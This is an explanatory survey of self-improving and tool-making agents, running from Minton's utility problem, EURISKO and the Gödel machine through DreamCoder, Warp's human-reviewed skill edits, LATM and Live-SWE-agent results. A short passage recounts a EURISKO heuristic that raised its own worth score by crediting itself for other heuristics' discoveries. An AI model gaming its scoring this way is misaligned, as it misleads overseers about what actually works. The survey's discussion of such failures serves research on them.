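A stored rule saves time when it applies, but the program also spends time checking whether it applies. Steven Minton called the resulting trade-off the utility problem. His program MORRIS, which Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, describes, kept part of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, gave the general condition: over time, the benefits of applying a piece of knowledge must exceed the costs of testing whether it applies. For a single rule, this means

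p · s > m

where p is the proportion of checks in which the rule applies, s is the average time it saves when it does, and m is the average time that one check takes.

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies and takes 6 milliseconds to check. If it applies in one check out of 20, it saves an average of 200 / 20 = 10 milliseconds per check, a net gain of 4 milliseconds. If it applies in one check out of 50, it saves an average of only 4 milliseconds, so the program loses 2 milliseconds per check even though the rule is still correct. With 500 rules that each save this little, all checked at every decision, the program would lose one second per decision.

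Another drawback of macro-operators is that they increase the number of options at each step, as Finkelstein and Markovitch point out in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*. With four basic moves and a six-step solution, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences to consider. Adding four macros gives eight options per step. If the macros shorten the solution to four steps, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences, so the program is no better off. If none of the macros fits the problem, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences, 64 times as many as before. A good search method avoids most of these sequences, but it still has to rule out more options.

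Minton's next program, PRODIGY, measured how useful its rules were. It learned by explanation, using a formal description of its task and its own planner to prove why a choice had succeeded or failed, then turning the proof into a rule. It monitored each rule in use and discarded those that took more time than they appeared to save. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's 1988 book on the system, reports that PRODIGY kept only about 20% of its rules. In three test domains, it solved problems two to three times as fast with these rules as without them, close to the speed-up from rules written by people. In two of the three domains, it did better than a method that learned macros.

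The savings were hard to attribute to individual rules. An ineffective rule that duplicates a good one can receive some of the credit, and the program may rate both wrongly. Training went best when Minton arranged the problems from easy to hard, because PRODIGY drew overly specific rules from long examples. Zito-Wolf also questions the size of the benefit. Rules that narrow a search should help exponentially more as problems grow, but the published results did not clearly show this.

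Zito-Wolf also notes that PRODIGY, Soar and STRIPS can learn only what their starting knowledge already implies. Learning can help them solve problems faster or find solutions that previously required too much search, but they can't learn a new fact about the world from a proof.

### EURISKO: editing the rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. A typical heuristic might be to look at extreme cases of a concept that seemed promising. AM's heuristics stayed fixed, but in Lenat's next program, EURISKO, each heuristic was an object in the programming language Lisp that the program could copy, alter and test, as AM had done with mathematical concepts. EURISKO could therefore revise its search methods as well as the concepts it found.

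EURISKO's best-known success came in a national tournament for a science-fiction war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships within a budget. Lenat entered fleets developed with the program in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. He had regularly reviewed its results, removed poor heuristics and pointed it towards better ones, and he estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win.

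Ren and colleagues recount that in 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber criticized EURISKO for relying on its user to interpret its output and prune unproductive heuristics, which left it with no reliable way to work out for itself which changes had helped. An incident that Lenat reported supports this criticism. EURISKO scored each heuristic for its worth, and one new heuristic quickly rose almost to the maximum by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat noticed the fault, which EURISKO's scoring had treated as a sign of worth.

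### The Gödel machine: changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, removes the human judge by requiring a mathematical proof. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a second program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, all of its software, its environment and its utility, a number that measures how well it does over its remaining lifetime. It may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

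E[utility if it switches now] > E[utility if it keeps the current code]

where E stands for the expected value. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better change later. A proof therefore shows that the new code is better than the old code and also better than waiting. The guarantee is only as good as the axioms, however. If they describe the environment wrongly, a change with a valid proof can still do harm.

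The axioms are the main practical obstacle. To prove that a new search tool would help, a programming agent would need a mathematical description of what users will ask for in the coming months, how their software behaves and how its own language model will respond to the tool's output. Nobody has such a description. Faster theorem proving would help with the separate problem of searching through many possible proofs, but it wouldn't supply the description. The machine could also never make some beneficial changes, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

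In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had worked on a less demanding alternative, the success-story algorithm. It keeps a change as long as the system has earned reward faster since the change than before it, and otherwise restores the earlier version. This requires only a record of rewards, but a lucky run can make a useless change look good. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent agent that rewrites its own code, also does without proofs and relies on test results.

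### DreamCoder: building a library by compression

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues at MIT presented in 2020, writes short programs and builds a library of functions from them. People give it a small programming language and a set of tasks, most of them in the form of example inputs and outputs. It then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates which functions each task is likely to need, so that the search can try those first.
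2. It looks for parts that the solutions have in common, and adds the most useful ones to the library as new functions.
3. It trains the neural network on the solved tasks and on invented ones, which it makes by running random programs written with the library.

The next search uses the larger library, so a program that was once too long to find may now take only a few function calls. To choose what to add, DreamCoder looks for the library that makes the following total small:

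size of the library + Σ size of each solution when written with that library

Suppose one program doubles every number in a list, another squares every number, and a third adds one to every number. Each takes 12 symbols: 10 to go through the list and build a new one, and 2 to specify the change to each number. Together they take 36 symbols. If DreamCoder stores the 10 common symbols as a function, each program needs only one symbol to call it and 2 for the change, so the total falls to 10 + 3 × 3 = 19. With only one of these programs, storing the function would raise the total from 12 to 13, so DreamCoder would leave it out. In practice, DreamCoder measures size by probability instead of counting symbols. It also rewrites solutions in many equivalent forms, since two programs may have the same structure without looking alike.

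In one experiment, DreamCoder started from a few basic operations of an early version of Lisp and took about five days on 64 processors to arrive at this same list function, which programmers call "map". In another, it learned to sort lists by building on simpler functions, one of which found the nth largest number. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same sorting program, using only the original operations, would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder also found 93% of a set of 60 physics formulas, after building functions for working with vectors.

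The formula deals with part of the utility problem, because a function has to shorten the solutions by more than it lengthens the library. It doesn't measure search time. Each added function gives the search more options to consider, but the neural network offsets some of the extra time by favouring the relevant ones.

### What a language model adds

STRIPS, Soar, PRODIGY and DreamCoder could only recombine what people had given them. STRIPS learned a plan for passing through closed doors because someone had already described an action for opening them. A language model trained on large amounts of code can write the missing action itself, for example a program that reads a file format it has no tool for. Libraries written by language models can therefore grow in ways their designers did not prepare for.

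Proof-based learning also required a complete and correct formal description of the task, which Zito-Wolf considered unrealistic for most dealings with the outside world. A language model can start from a request in ordinary English and fill many of the gaps with what it learned in training. Its guesses may be wrong, whereas a STRIPS plan was guaranteed to work if the description was right and the robot carried out its actions as intended.

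A language model can also select a stored procedure more easily than STRIPS could. Fikes and colleagues worried that a long macro-operator would have too many preconditions for STRIPS to check. They wanted to keep only the main ones and ignore, for instance, whether each door on the route was open, but they had no method for deciding which were the main ones. A language model can write a one-sentence description of a tool and later judge from it whether the tool suits a task, without testing every condition.

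EURISKO and the Gödel machine lacked a good source of changes to try. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown concluded that AM had done well partly because a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. The same kind of change to a longer program, such as a heuristic, usually produces something useless. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about later self-modifying systems, which had to search through low-level code or the weights of neural networks. A language model can propose a change in response to a particular failure, which makes far fewer of its proposals nonsense. A test or a judge still has to choose among them, as Lenat did for EURISKO.

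## What separates a fixed extension from one the agent builds

The Codex shell tool is a fixed extension, because engineers designed it and the agent can't change it. A converter that an agent writes, tests and saves for next week's sales reports is self-built. Many systems fall between the two, and researchers and companies often describe them with the same words.

### Five questions

Five questions help to place such a system:

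1. Who writes the extension? It may be a person, the agent or another program.
2. What triggers the writing? An agent may write a tool because a command has just failed, or it may run on a schedule and look for recurring problems in finished work.
3. Does the extension outlast the task? If it does, it can save work later, but its faults also carry over.
4. Who decides that it stays? The agent, an automatic test or a person may decide. Sometimes nobody does, because the software keeps everything.
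5. Can the method of making extensions itself change? An agent may produce hundreds of tools by following a procedure that people wrote and that it can't edit.

Whether an extension is fixed or self-built depends only on who wrote it. Its other properties, such as how long it lasts, affect what the agent's owner can expect from it. A tool that disappears after an hour needs less checking than one that every later task will use.

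### The update rule

Ren and colleagues write the update rule as Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₁, …, Σₜ, E), where U produces the next scaffold from the earlier scaffolds and E, the output of the agent's runs. U includes whoever decides what to keep, even if that is a person. An extension outlasts the task only if it becomes part of Σₜ₊₁. The update method itself can change only if the agent's updates can modify U, for instance because U is a set of instructions stored in the scaffold.

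Suppose an agent has written the sales-report converter as a script. If the software deletes the script at the end of the task, the scaffold is unchanged (Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ). If the agent saves it in a folder that the scaffold lists at the start of every session, the set of tools grows from T to T ∪ {converter}. If the script stays on the disk but no prompt, memory file or tool list mentions it, the scaffold is also unchanged, and next week the agent will probably write the converter again.

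Similarly, correcting a piece of work that the user then keeps doesn't by itself improve the agent, as Liu, Feng and colleagues point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improvement methods.

### Skills that act on the task and skills that act on the agent

Ren and colleagues divide skills by what they change when the agent uses them. An object-level skill, such as a routine for collecting wood in a video game, acts on the task or the outside world. Learning the routine changes the scaffold, but each later use only adds wood to the player's supplies. A meta-level skill acts on the agent itself, for example by writing a new tool, reorganising its memory or editing its prompts, so each use can change the scaffold.

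Some meta-level skills work like a software installer. An agent runs the skill once and benefits from the change it leaves behind. Ren and colleagues still count these as skills, unlike one-off actions that leave no trace, because other agents, or the same agent in another session, can run them too.

Meta-level skills are also stored in the scaffold, so they could edit themselves or each other. The agent would then be changing U, its own method of improvement.

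### Reviewed skill edits at Warp

Warp, a company that makes software for programmers, uses skills of both kinds. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent*, a guide for customers, starts from an agent that sorts incoming reports about a software project and labels them, for instance as ready for a programmer or as lacking information. Its skill for doing this is object-level. A second agent runs once a week with a meta-level skill:

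1. A script collects the past week's corrections by the people who maintain the project, such as changed labels, reopened reports and comments explaining what was wrong.
2. The agent compares each correction with the original decision and looks for a principle that would have prevented the mistake.
3. It edits a skill file with guidance for this particular project and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the stored files.
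4. A person reads the proposal and either merges it, which puts the change into effect, or closes it.

Warp recommends broad principles over narrow rules, since a narrow rule fails in situations its writer didn't foresee. One example is to check that a bug report gives a newcomer enough context to reproduce the fault. Warp also tells customers not to skip the review, because a bad change that nobody notices "creates more work than it saves". The weekly agent may edit only the project's own file, not the shared sorting skill, and its instructions give it no way to revise its own procedure.

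The need for a human judge depends partly on the task. Warp's *Building a skill optimization loop* describes a skill for moving websites to a new platform and an "observer" skill that tries it on several sites and checks the results for differences in appearance and behavior. Replies on social media can't be checked this way. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* explains that an agent can't post a batch of replies, wait to see whether people trust the company more, and try again.

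### Hard cases

| Case | Who writes it | What triggers the writing | Does it outlast the task? | Who decides that it stays | Can the agent change the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which learns when to call its tools | People | The researchers' plans | Yes | The researchers | No |
| A script that an agent writes once and discards, as in PAL | The agent | The current problem | No | Nobody, since the software discards it | No |
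| A search index that grows | People write the documents, and software adds them by a fixed rule | The arrival of a document | Yes | Nobody, since everything stays | No |
| A ready-made tool that an agent installs | Another developer | The developer's plans (the agent's task triggers only the installation) | Yes, until someone removes it | The agent, or a user who must give permission | No |
| Skill edits that people approve, as at Warp | The agent | People's corrections, on a weekly schedule | Yes | A person | No |
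| Tools that an agent makes for one task and drops | The agent | A difficulty in the task | No | Nobody, since the software drops them | Usually not |
| An agent found by automated search and then frozen | The search program, using a language model | A search before the agent goes into use | Yes | Test scores, then the people who deploy it | No |

Training changed Toolformer's weights but not its tools. Liu and colleagues add that learning to use the available tools does not show that a model can handle changes to those tools after training.

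Installing a ready-made tool is the reverse case. The agent chooses to change its scaffold permanently, but somebody else wrote the tool. The extension is therefore fixed, even though the agent's collection of extensions changes. That change may matter more to a security reviewer than who wrote the tool, because the agent now runs code that its owner never chose.

Neither the discarded script nor the one-task tool is kept for the next task. They differ only in how often the agent uses them. PAL runs each script once, whereas an agent that repairs software might write a search tool early on and call it fifty times before it finishes.

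A frozen agent is self-built but stays fixed while in use. ADAS and AFlow search automatically for good arrangements of model calls and code, and people can reuse the resulting designs in later runs. Liu and colleagues warn that such a search needs a different evaluation from continuing adaptation. A high score at the end of the search doesn't measure how well the agent will do once its tasks change.

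### What a new tool adds to a command line

An agent with a command line can already write and run any program. It could write the sales-report converter from scratch every week, so a stored converter may seem to add nothing.

In principle this is right. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers all yes-or-no tasks that some program can solve with the help of a resource A, such as a source of answers:

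C(A) = {D : D ≤ᴛ A}

Here D ≤ᴛ A means that a program with access to A can correctly answer every case of task D. Lu proves that an agent that revises itself by computation always stays within C(A), even if it also rewrites how it improves itself.

However, C(A) allows unlimited time and memory, and it includes a task whenever a suitable program exists, whether or not the agent could find it. As Lu notes, a program can contain any fixed, finite body of data. A price list that the agent has never seen therefore adds nothing to C(A), because some possible program already includes a copy. By this standard, RAG's copy of Wikipedia added nothing either. The objection is too broad, because it would make nearly every extension worthless, including those that people build.

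Finding the right program takes information as well as computation. One of Lu's examples concerns a hidden rule about binary numbers. One program answers yes if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and another answers yes if the third digit from the end is 1. Both answer no for 3 (011) and yes for 5 (101) and 6 (110), but they disagree on 1 (001). The command line can run either program, so an agent that has tested only 3, 5 and 6 can't tell which one it needs. If it then tests 1 and stores the right program, it doesn't have to repeat the search in later tasks.

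An agent also has a limited number of steps and a limited context window, and it makes mistakes. Suppose that it needs 20 commands to convert a report by hand. Writing and testing a converter takes 30 commands, and after that each report takes one. For k reports, the totals are

20k without the converter, and 30 + k with it

The converter reduces the total number of commands from the second report onwards. The agent needs 32 commands instead of 40 for two reports, and 40 instead of 200 for ten. If each command and its output take up 500 tokens, ten reports take 20,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

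Building a converter can also reduce errors. Suppose each command has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake. Converting a report by hand takes 20 commands, so the agent gets it right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With a working converter it needs only one command, so the probability is 98%. If there is a 10% chance that the converter has a fault that ruins its output, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%, and the fault would spoil all ten reports. These numbers are invented, and the advantage would usually be smaller because real agents notice some of their mistakes.

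The objection has some force against adding an entry to the agent's tool list, because within a single task, a plain script run from the command line gives the same savings. Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent, starts with little more than a command line and writes such scripts as it works. Storing a script helps only if a later task needs it and the agent finds it, and Liu and colleagues note that a larger set of tools does not by itself lead to better tool use.

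Working something out afresh can also be better than keeping and improving an earlier procedure. In one of Lu's experiments, programs identified a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. Midway through, the most common kind of input changed. Lu measured the average share of inputs a program could answer with certainty before it had fully identified the rule. After the change, the figure was 9% for a program with a fixed way of choosing questions, 45% for one that searched for a new way each time, and 50% for one that kept and revised its earlier way. A simple method that chose the best question for the current sample of inputs did better than all three, and took less computation than the program that revised its earlier way. The experiment involved no language model, so it is weak evidence about agents.

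### "Self-improving" and "self-evolving"

Anthropic's *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude* (2026), an announcement for an event with Warp's founder, describes agents that "rewrite their own skills to do better next time". In Warp's guide, a person has to approve each rewrite, so whether the agent counts as self-improving depends on whether the definition allows human approval.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) sets out five levels, inspired by the standard levels of automated driving:

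| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since people make every change |
| 2 | It proposes changes, and people check and apply them |
| 3 | It proposes, checks and applies changes, but can't alter its method of improvement |
| 4 | It can also rewrite that method, within a limited field |
| 5 | It can do this across a broad and changing range of fields |

Warp's reviewed edits fit level 2, which the survey treats as a precursor to self-improvement. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) would also exclude them. It defines an agent as self-evolving only if a signal of success or failure guides its changes, the changes last beyond the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without approval at each step.

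*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) has looser criteria. It requires lasting changes that respond to the agent's own experience and aim to improve performance, and the agent must start some of the learning itself. But it treats complete independence from people as an aspiration, and its scale runs from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution". Warp's agent could qualify near the lower end because it reflects on mistakes in earlier work and its edits last, although people set the schedule and make the final decision.

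Definitions also differ on whether to include a growing search index. Lin and colleagues exclude it, giving RAG as an example, because nothing steers the additions towards better performance. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, requires only that the agent itself change and that it keep and reuse such changes over repeated cycles. An index that is part of the agent's memory could meet that standard, but it would fail the survey's stricter version, which requires every change to first pass a test of whether it improves performance on later tasks.

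Classifications of the frozen agent also differ. Lin and colleagues list AFlow among self-evolving systems. On the five-level scale, an automatic search that tests and adopts its own designs would be at level 3, but the finished agent, which runs in a fixed form, would be at level 1.

Some authors use "evolution" for changes that have no direction. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite skill files written by human experts, without trying the files on a task or receiving feedback. After thirty rounds, agents using the files scored an average of 15 percentage points lower on SkillsBench, a test of how well agents perform with skill files. This "self-evolution" fits neither Lin and colleagues' definition nor that of Gao, Geng and colleagues, because both require feedback or experience to guide the changes.

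"Recursive self-improvement" is a narrower term for systems that can also change how they improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the criticism that most current agents can't do this because people hard-code the improvement procedure, making it rigid where flexibility would help most. Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, describes a system that can revise part of the procedure. Before testing a change to itself, the system predicts which tasks the change will help or harm, and later uses the results to correct the model that makes these predictions.

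## How a language model writes a tool, before a task and during it

A language model can write a tool before the work begins, from solved examples of a task that will come up again, or in the middle of a task, after it has seen what its existing commands do badly. Research on tools written in advance goes back to LATM ("LLMs as tool makers"), a 2023 method in which one model writes a tool and a cheaper model uses it. LATM used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now several generations old, so its scores are dated, but the procedure and the cost calculation still apply.

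### Making a tool from six solved problems

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, tested the method on six types of problem, such as sorting words or working out the order of five objects from clues. For each type, they gave GPT-4 six problems with their answers. GPT-4 handled the first three of these steps and GPT-3.5 the last:

1. Proposing: GPT-4 sees three of the solved problems and writes a general Python function for problems of that type. If the function doesn't run, the software adds the error message to the conversation and GPT-4 tries again, within a limit of three retries.
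2. Testing: GPT-4 writes code that turns each of the other three problems into a call to the function, and the software compares the results with the known answers. If a test fails, GPT-4 can correct the call but not the function.
3. Wrapping: GPT-4 combines the function and the three worked calls into a single text, the wrapped tool.
4. Use: GPT-3.5 receives the wrapped tool with a new problem and writes a similar call. The software runs it and, where necessary, converts the result into the required form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

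Testing does not fix a wrong function, so the attempt fails. In 60 attempts at making tools, error messages from testing helped the model correct itself only twice. The tests were more useful for providing example calls, from which GPT-3.5 could learn to turn a question in English into arguments for the function. People still had to write the prompts, sort the problems into types and supply the six answers.

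### A meeting scheduler

One of the six tasks was to find the earliest time at which two people could meet. In one problem, they need an hour and are free at these times:

- A: 14:30–15:30, and the half-hours that start at 12:00, 13:00 and 17:30
- B: 09:00–11:00, 15:30–16:30, and the half-hours that start at 12:00, 13:00 and 17:30

GPT-4's function takes the two lists of free intervals, here in order of time, and the length of the meeting in minutes. It compares each of A's intervals with each of B's and calculates

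overlap = (earlier of the two end times) − (later of the two start times)

The function stops at the first overlap that is long enough for the meeting. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, including these five:

| A is free | B is free | Later start | Earlier end | Overlap in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:30 | 09:00–11:00 | 12:00 | 11:00 | −60 |
| 12:00–12:30 | 12:00–12:30 | 12:00 | 12:30 | 30 |
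| 13:00–13:30 | 13:00–13:30 | 13:00 | 13:30 | 30 |
| 14:30–15:30 | 15:30–16:30 | 15:30 | 15:30 | 0 |
| 17:30–18:00 | 17:30–18:00 | 17:30 | 18:00 | 30 |

A negative number means there is a gap between the two intervals. No pair reaches 60 minutes, so no time slot works. For a half-hour meeting, the function would have stopped at the second pair and returned 12:00.

GPT-3.5 only has to copy the times into two lists and add the number 60. But the function accepts exactly two people, and its first match is the earliest one only if both lists are in chronological order. Three test problems of the same form as this one would not expose either limit.

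### Accuracy with and without the tools

Cai and colleagues tested each tool on 240 new problems. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with the tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put five objects in order from clues (logical deduction) | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Track five objects as people swap them | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
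| Close a sequence of open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sort words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Find a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Schedule a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

The rise from 18.9% to 100% on scheduling partly reflects a weak baseline. On the first four tasks, the prompts for the models without tools included examples of step-by-step reasoning. On remainders and scheduling, the prompts included only example questions and answers, which gave the models less help. Reasoning in words would have failed on the remainder task anyway, because the answer to one problem can be any number up to 1,188,877, and GPT-4's function tries them all.

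Logical deduction gained the least. Its tool goes through the 5! = 120 possible orders and returns the first that satisfies every condition. GPT-3.5 has to translate the clues into those conditions, for example by turning "The gray book is to the right of the orange book" into a comparison of two positions. Since the tool checks every order, most of the remaining errors presumably come from the translation, as they did with the MRKL calculator. With the bracket tool, GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself when it copied the sequence into the call, and it ended up less accurate than GPT-3.5.

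Cai and colleagues compared the tools with reasoning in words, but not with PAL's approach, in which GPT-3.5 would have written a new program for each problem. On brackets, sorting and remainders, GPT-3.5 made a valid tool in all five of its attempts, so it could probably have solved many of those problems with its own code. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from running any program at all, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of reusing GPT-4's tools. It does show that GPT-4's reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. When GPT-3.5 received that reasoning in words instead of a tool, it solved only 36.8% of the logical deduction problems, fewer than with reasoning examples written by people.

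### When a tool pays for itself

Let C be the price of a call to the strong model, c the price of a call to the cheap one, k the number of strong-model calls needed to make the tool, and n the number of problems. The total costs are

nC if the strong model solves every problem, and kC + nc with the tool

The tool is cheaper once nC > kC + nc, which means

n > kC / (C − c)

When Cai and colleagues wrote their paper, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call. With C = 15c, the condition becomes n > 15k/14, or about 1.07k. A tool that takes six calls to make therefore saves money from the seventh problem onward, when the total is 105c without the tool and 97c with it. For all 240 test problems, the total would be 3,600c without the tool and 330c with it.

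Failed attempts raise the threshold. If each attempt takes k calls and succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, and the condition becomes

n > kC / (p(C − c))

GPT-4 made a valid scheduling tool in three of five attempts. At that success rate (p = 0.6) and with k = 6, the tool yields a net saving from the eleventh problem onward.

The price ratio matters more when the two models are closer in price. If the cheap model costs half as much as the strong one, the tool has to be used on more than 2k problems to save money. If one model does both jobs, C equals c and the tool never saves money by this calculation. It is then worth making only if it improves accuracy or replaces a long series of steps with a short one, as the sales-report converter does. The formula treats all calls to a model as equally long, but in LATM each call to make a tool includes the whole earlier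 conversation, and each call to use one includes the wrapped tool, so real savings would differ.

The two options differ in accuracy as well as cost. On scheduling, GPT-3.5 with the tool was cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 alone. On logical deduction, it was cheaper but 9 percentage points less accurate.

### Recognising a new type of problem

A service that answers many users receives different types of problem in no particular order. To handle this, Cai and colleagues added a third role, the dispatcher, and assigned it to GPT-3.5. The dispatcher's prompt lists the stored functions with their descriptions. For each request, the dispatcher either names the type of problem, which determines the tool, or answers "unknown". The strong model or a person then solves the unknown problem, and the system saves the solution. Once it has enough examples of that type, it can make a new tool.

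In a test with 100 problems from all six types, the dispatcher chose the right tool 95% of the time. In another test, two of four types had no tool, and the dispatcher correctly decided whether a new one was needed 96% of the time. The six types look very different from one another, so this was an easy test.

Cai and colleagues call the store of tools a functional cache, which saves methods rather than answers. A saved method for scheduling a meeting can also help with one between two new people at new times, whereas an ordinary cache can return a saved answer only when nearly the same question comes up again.

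CREATOR, a system that Qian, Han and colleagues also published in 2023, makes a new tool for every problem. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the model first writes a general tool for the problem and then applies it to the particular case. PAL has no separate stage for writing the general method. Because CREATOR doesn't reuse its tools, n in the cost formula is always 1 and the cost of making a tool is never spread over later problems, so any benefit has to come from better answers.

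### Live-SWE-agent: tools made during the task

LATM works only when someone can collect solved examples beforehand. An agent that repairs software rarely has such examples, because each fault is different. Ren and colleagues distinguish systems that write a tool when the existing ones fail from systems that explore on their own and collect tools for possible later use. Live-SWE-agent (November 2025) writes tools for the fault it is repairing.

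Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. They left the agent loop as it was and changed only the text that the model receives:

- The instructions at the start explain how to write a tool as a Python script, with an example. They add that the tool doesn't have to be general.
- After each command, the software adds a reminder to look back over the work so far and "decide if there are any tools you can create" for the current task.

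Each tool is a script that the agent runs from the command line and can revise at any point. For each fault, the agent can take up to 250 steps and spend up to $3. The scripts don't carry over to the next fault, although Xia and colleagues suggest storing useful ones as skills.

The instructions include the sentence "You should at least create a simple edit tool", so the agent makes its editor because it was told to, which doesn't show that the model noticed a need for one. The original mini-SWE-agent could also write scripts, and its instructions recommend writing one to reproduce the fault. A comparison of the two agents therefore measures the effect of prompting a model to make tools.

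### A search tool, a record reader and other scripts

One of the agent's scripts searches a project's code when the agent runs a short command such as `python search_code.py 'code' src/`. The script skips folders that rarely matter, such as those for version history and installed packages. It prints the lines around each match, so the agent can see how the project uses the code, and it stops after 20 matches to save space in the context window. An ordinary shell command can do the same but needs many options. Xia and colleagues found that without such tools the agent often took several steps to find the code it was looking for.

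Another script edits files and prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't there. The standard command `sed` reports success in that case, so an agent could continue as if the edit had worked. SWE-agent's hand-designed interface already included short search results and clear feedback. The model may have learned these features from similar tools in its training data rather than arriving at them independently.

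The record reader is more specialised. The agent was working on Open Library, an online book catalogue that uses MARC, a format libraries use to exchange catalogue records. Some MARC files are binary, so printing them gives mostly unreadable characters. The agent wrote a script that loads a record with the project's own code, then prints the language-related fields and the information the project extracts from them. It could then inspect the project's test records and check a possible repair against them.

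Xia and colleagues' main argument for making tools during a task is that nobody can foresee every tool it will need, such as the MARC reader in this one. They also argue against supplying every conceivable tool in advance, because a long list can mislead the model. In a project written in the programming language Go, the agent made a script that finds definitions, imports and every use of a given name. The agent then fixed a fault that the best earlier agent had failed to fix.

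### Results on real software faults

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from Python projects. An agent solves one if its repair passes the project's tests. Xia and colleagues compared their agent with the published scores of mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Solved by mini-SWE-agent | Solved by Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
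| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

SWE-Bench Pro is harder, with 731 public problems in four programming languages. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of them and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. SWE-agent has commands designed by people and nearly 7,000 lines of code. On a set of 60 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%.

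The result on SWE-Bench Pro was the best published at the time, but newer models have passed it. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% with only a command line. The older test has lost credibility. Epoch AI's score-tracking page for it, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed". In *SWE-ABS* (2026), stricter tests reduced the score of Claude 4.5 Sonnet with only a command line from 70.6% to 54.4%, so many of the accepted repairs were wrong or incomplete. That drop is more than three times Live-SWE-agent's 4.8-point gain with the same model, and the totals don't show how much of the gain would remain under stricter tests.

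### How much the sample sizes allow

Two agents that attempt the same problems will differ on some of them by luck. Let a be the number of problems that only the first agent solves and b the number that only the second solves. Problems that both solve, or both fail, don't help to decide which is better. As a rule of thumb, chance alone would produce the difference less than 5% of the time if

|a − b| > 1.96 · √(a + b)

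With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 377 of the 500 problems and mini-SWE-agent 353, so a − b = 24. This passes the test if the two agents got different results on fewer than 150 problems. The totals don't show that number, but two other experiments suggest how large it might be:

- *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with an agent that programs its own control loop, using GPT-5.4 for both. Of 300 problems, 16 were solved only by the new agent and 13 only by mini-SWE-agent. The totals of 171 and 168 are therefore no evidence of a real difference.
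- Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, gave GPT-5 extra hints about which files mattered. It solved 39 problems out of 500 that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. Even this gain of 15 problems narrowly missed the usual standard, with a 8% probability of a difference at least that large by chance.

If the agents in Xia and colleagues' comparison also differed on 10 to 13% of the problems, the 24 extra repairs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet are unlikely to be luck. The gains with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro, 16 problems each, are borderline. All four models improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference is also about 16 problems, but out of 731. Luck would be an unlikely explanation there only if the two agents differed on fewer than 67 problems, or 9%, and agents with such different designs probably differed on more.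 Live-SWE-agent therefore seems to have done about as well on that benchmark as an agent with human-designed tools.

The rule covers only chance variation within one pair of runs. Xia and colleagues took mini-SWE-agent's scores from its published results instead of rerunning it under the same conditions, which adds some further uncertainty.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, they used a random set of 50 of the 500 problems:

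| Version, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Solved | Average number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No prompting to make tools | 62% (31 problems) | 0 |
| Instructions at the start only | 64% (32 problems) | 2.92 |
| Instructions and a reminder after each step | 76% (38 problems) | 3.28 |

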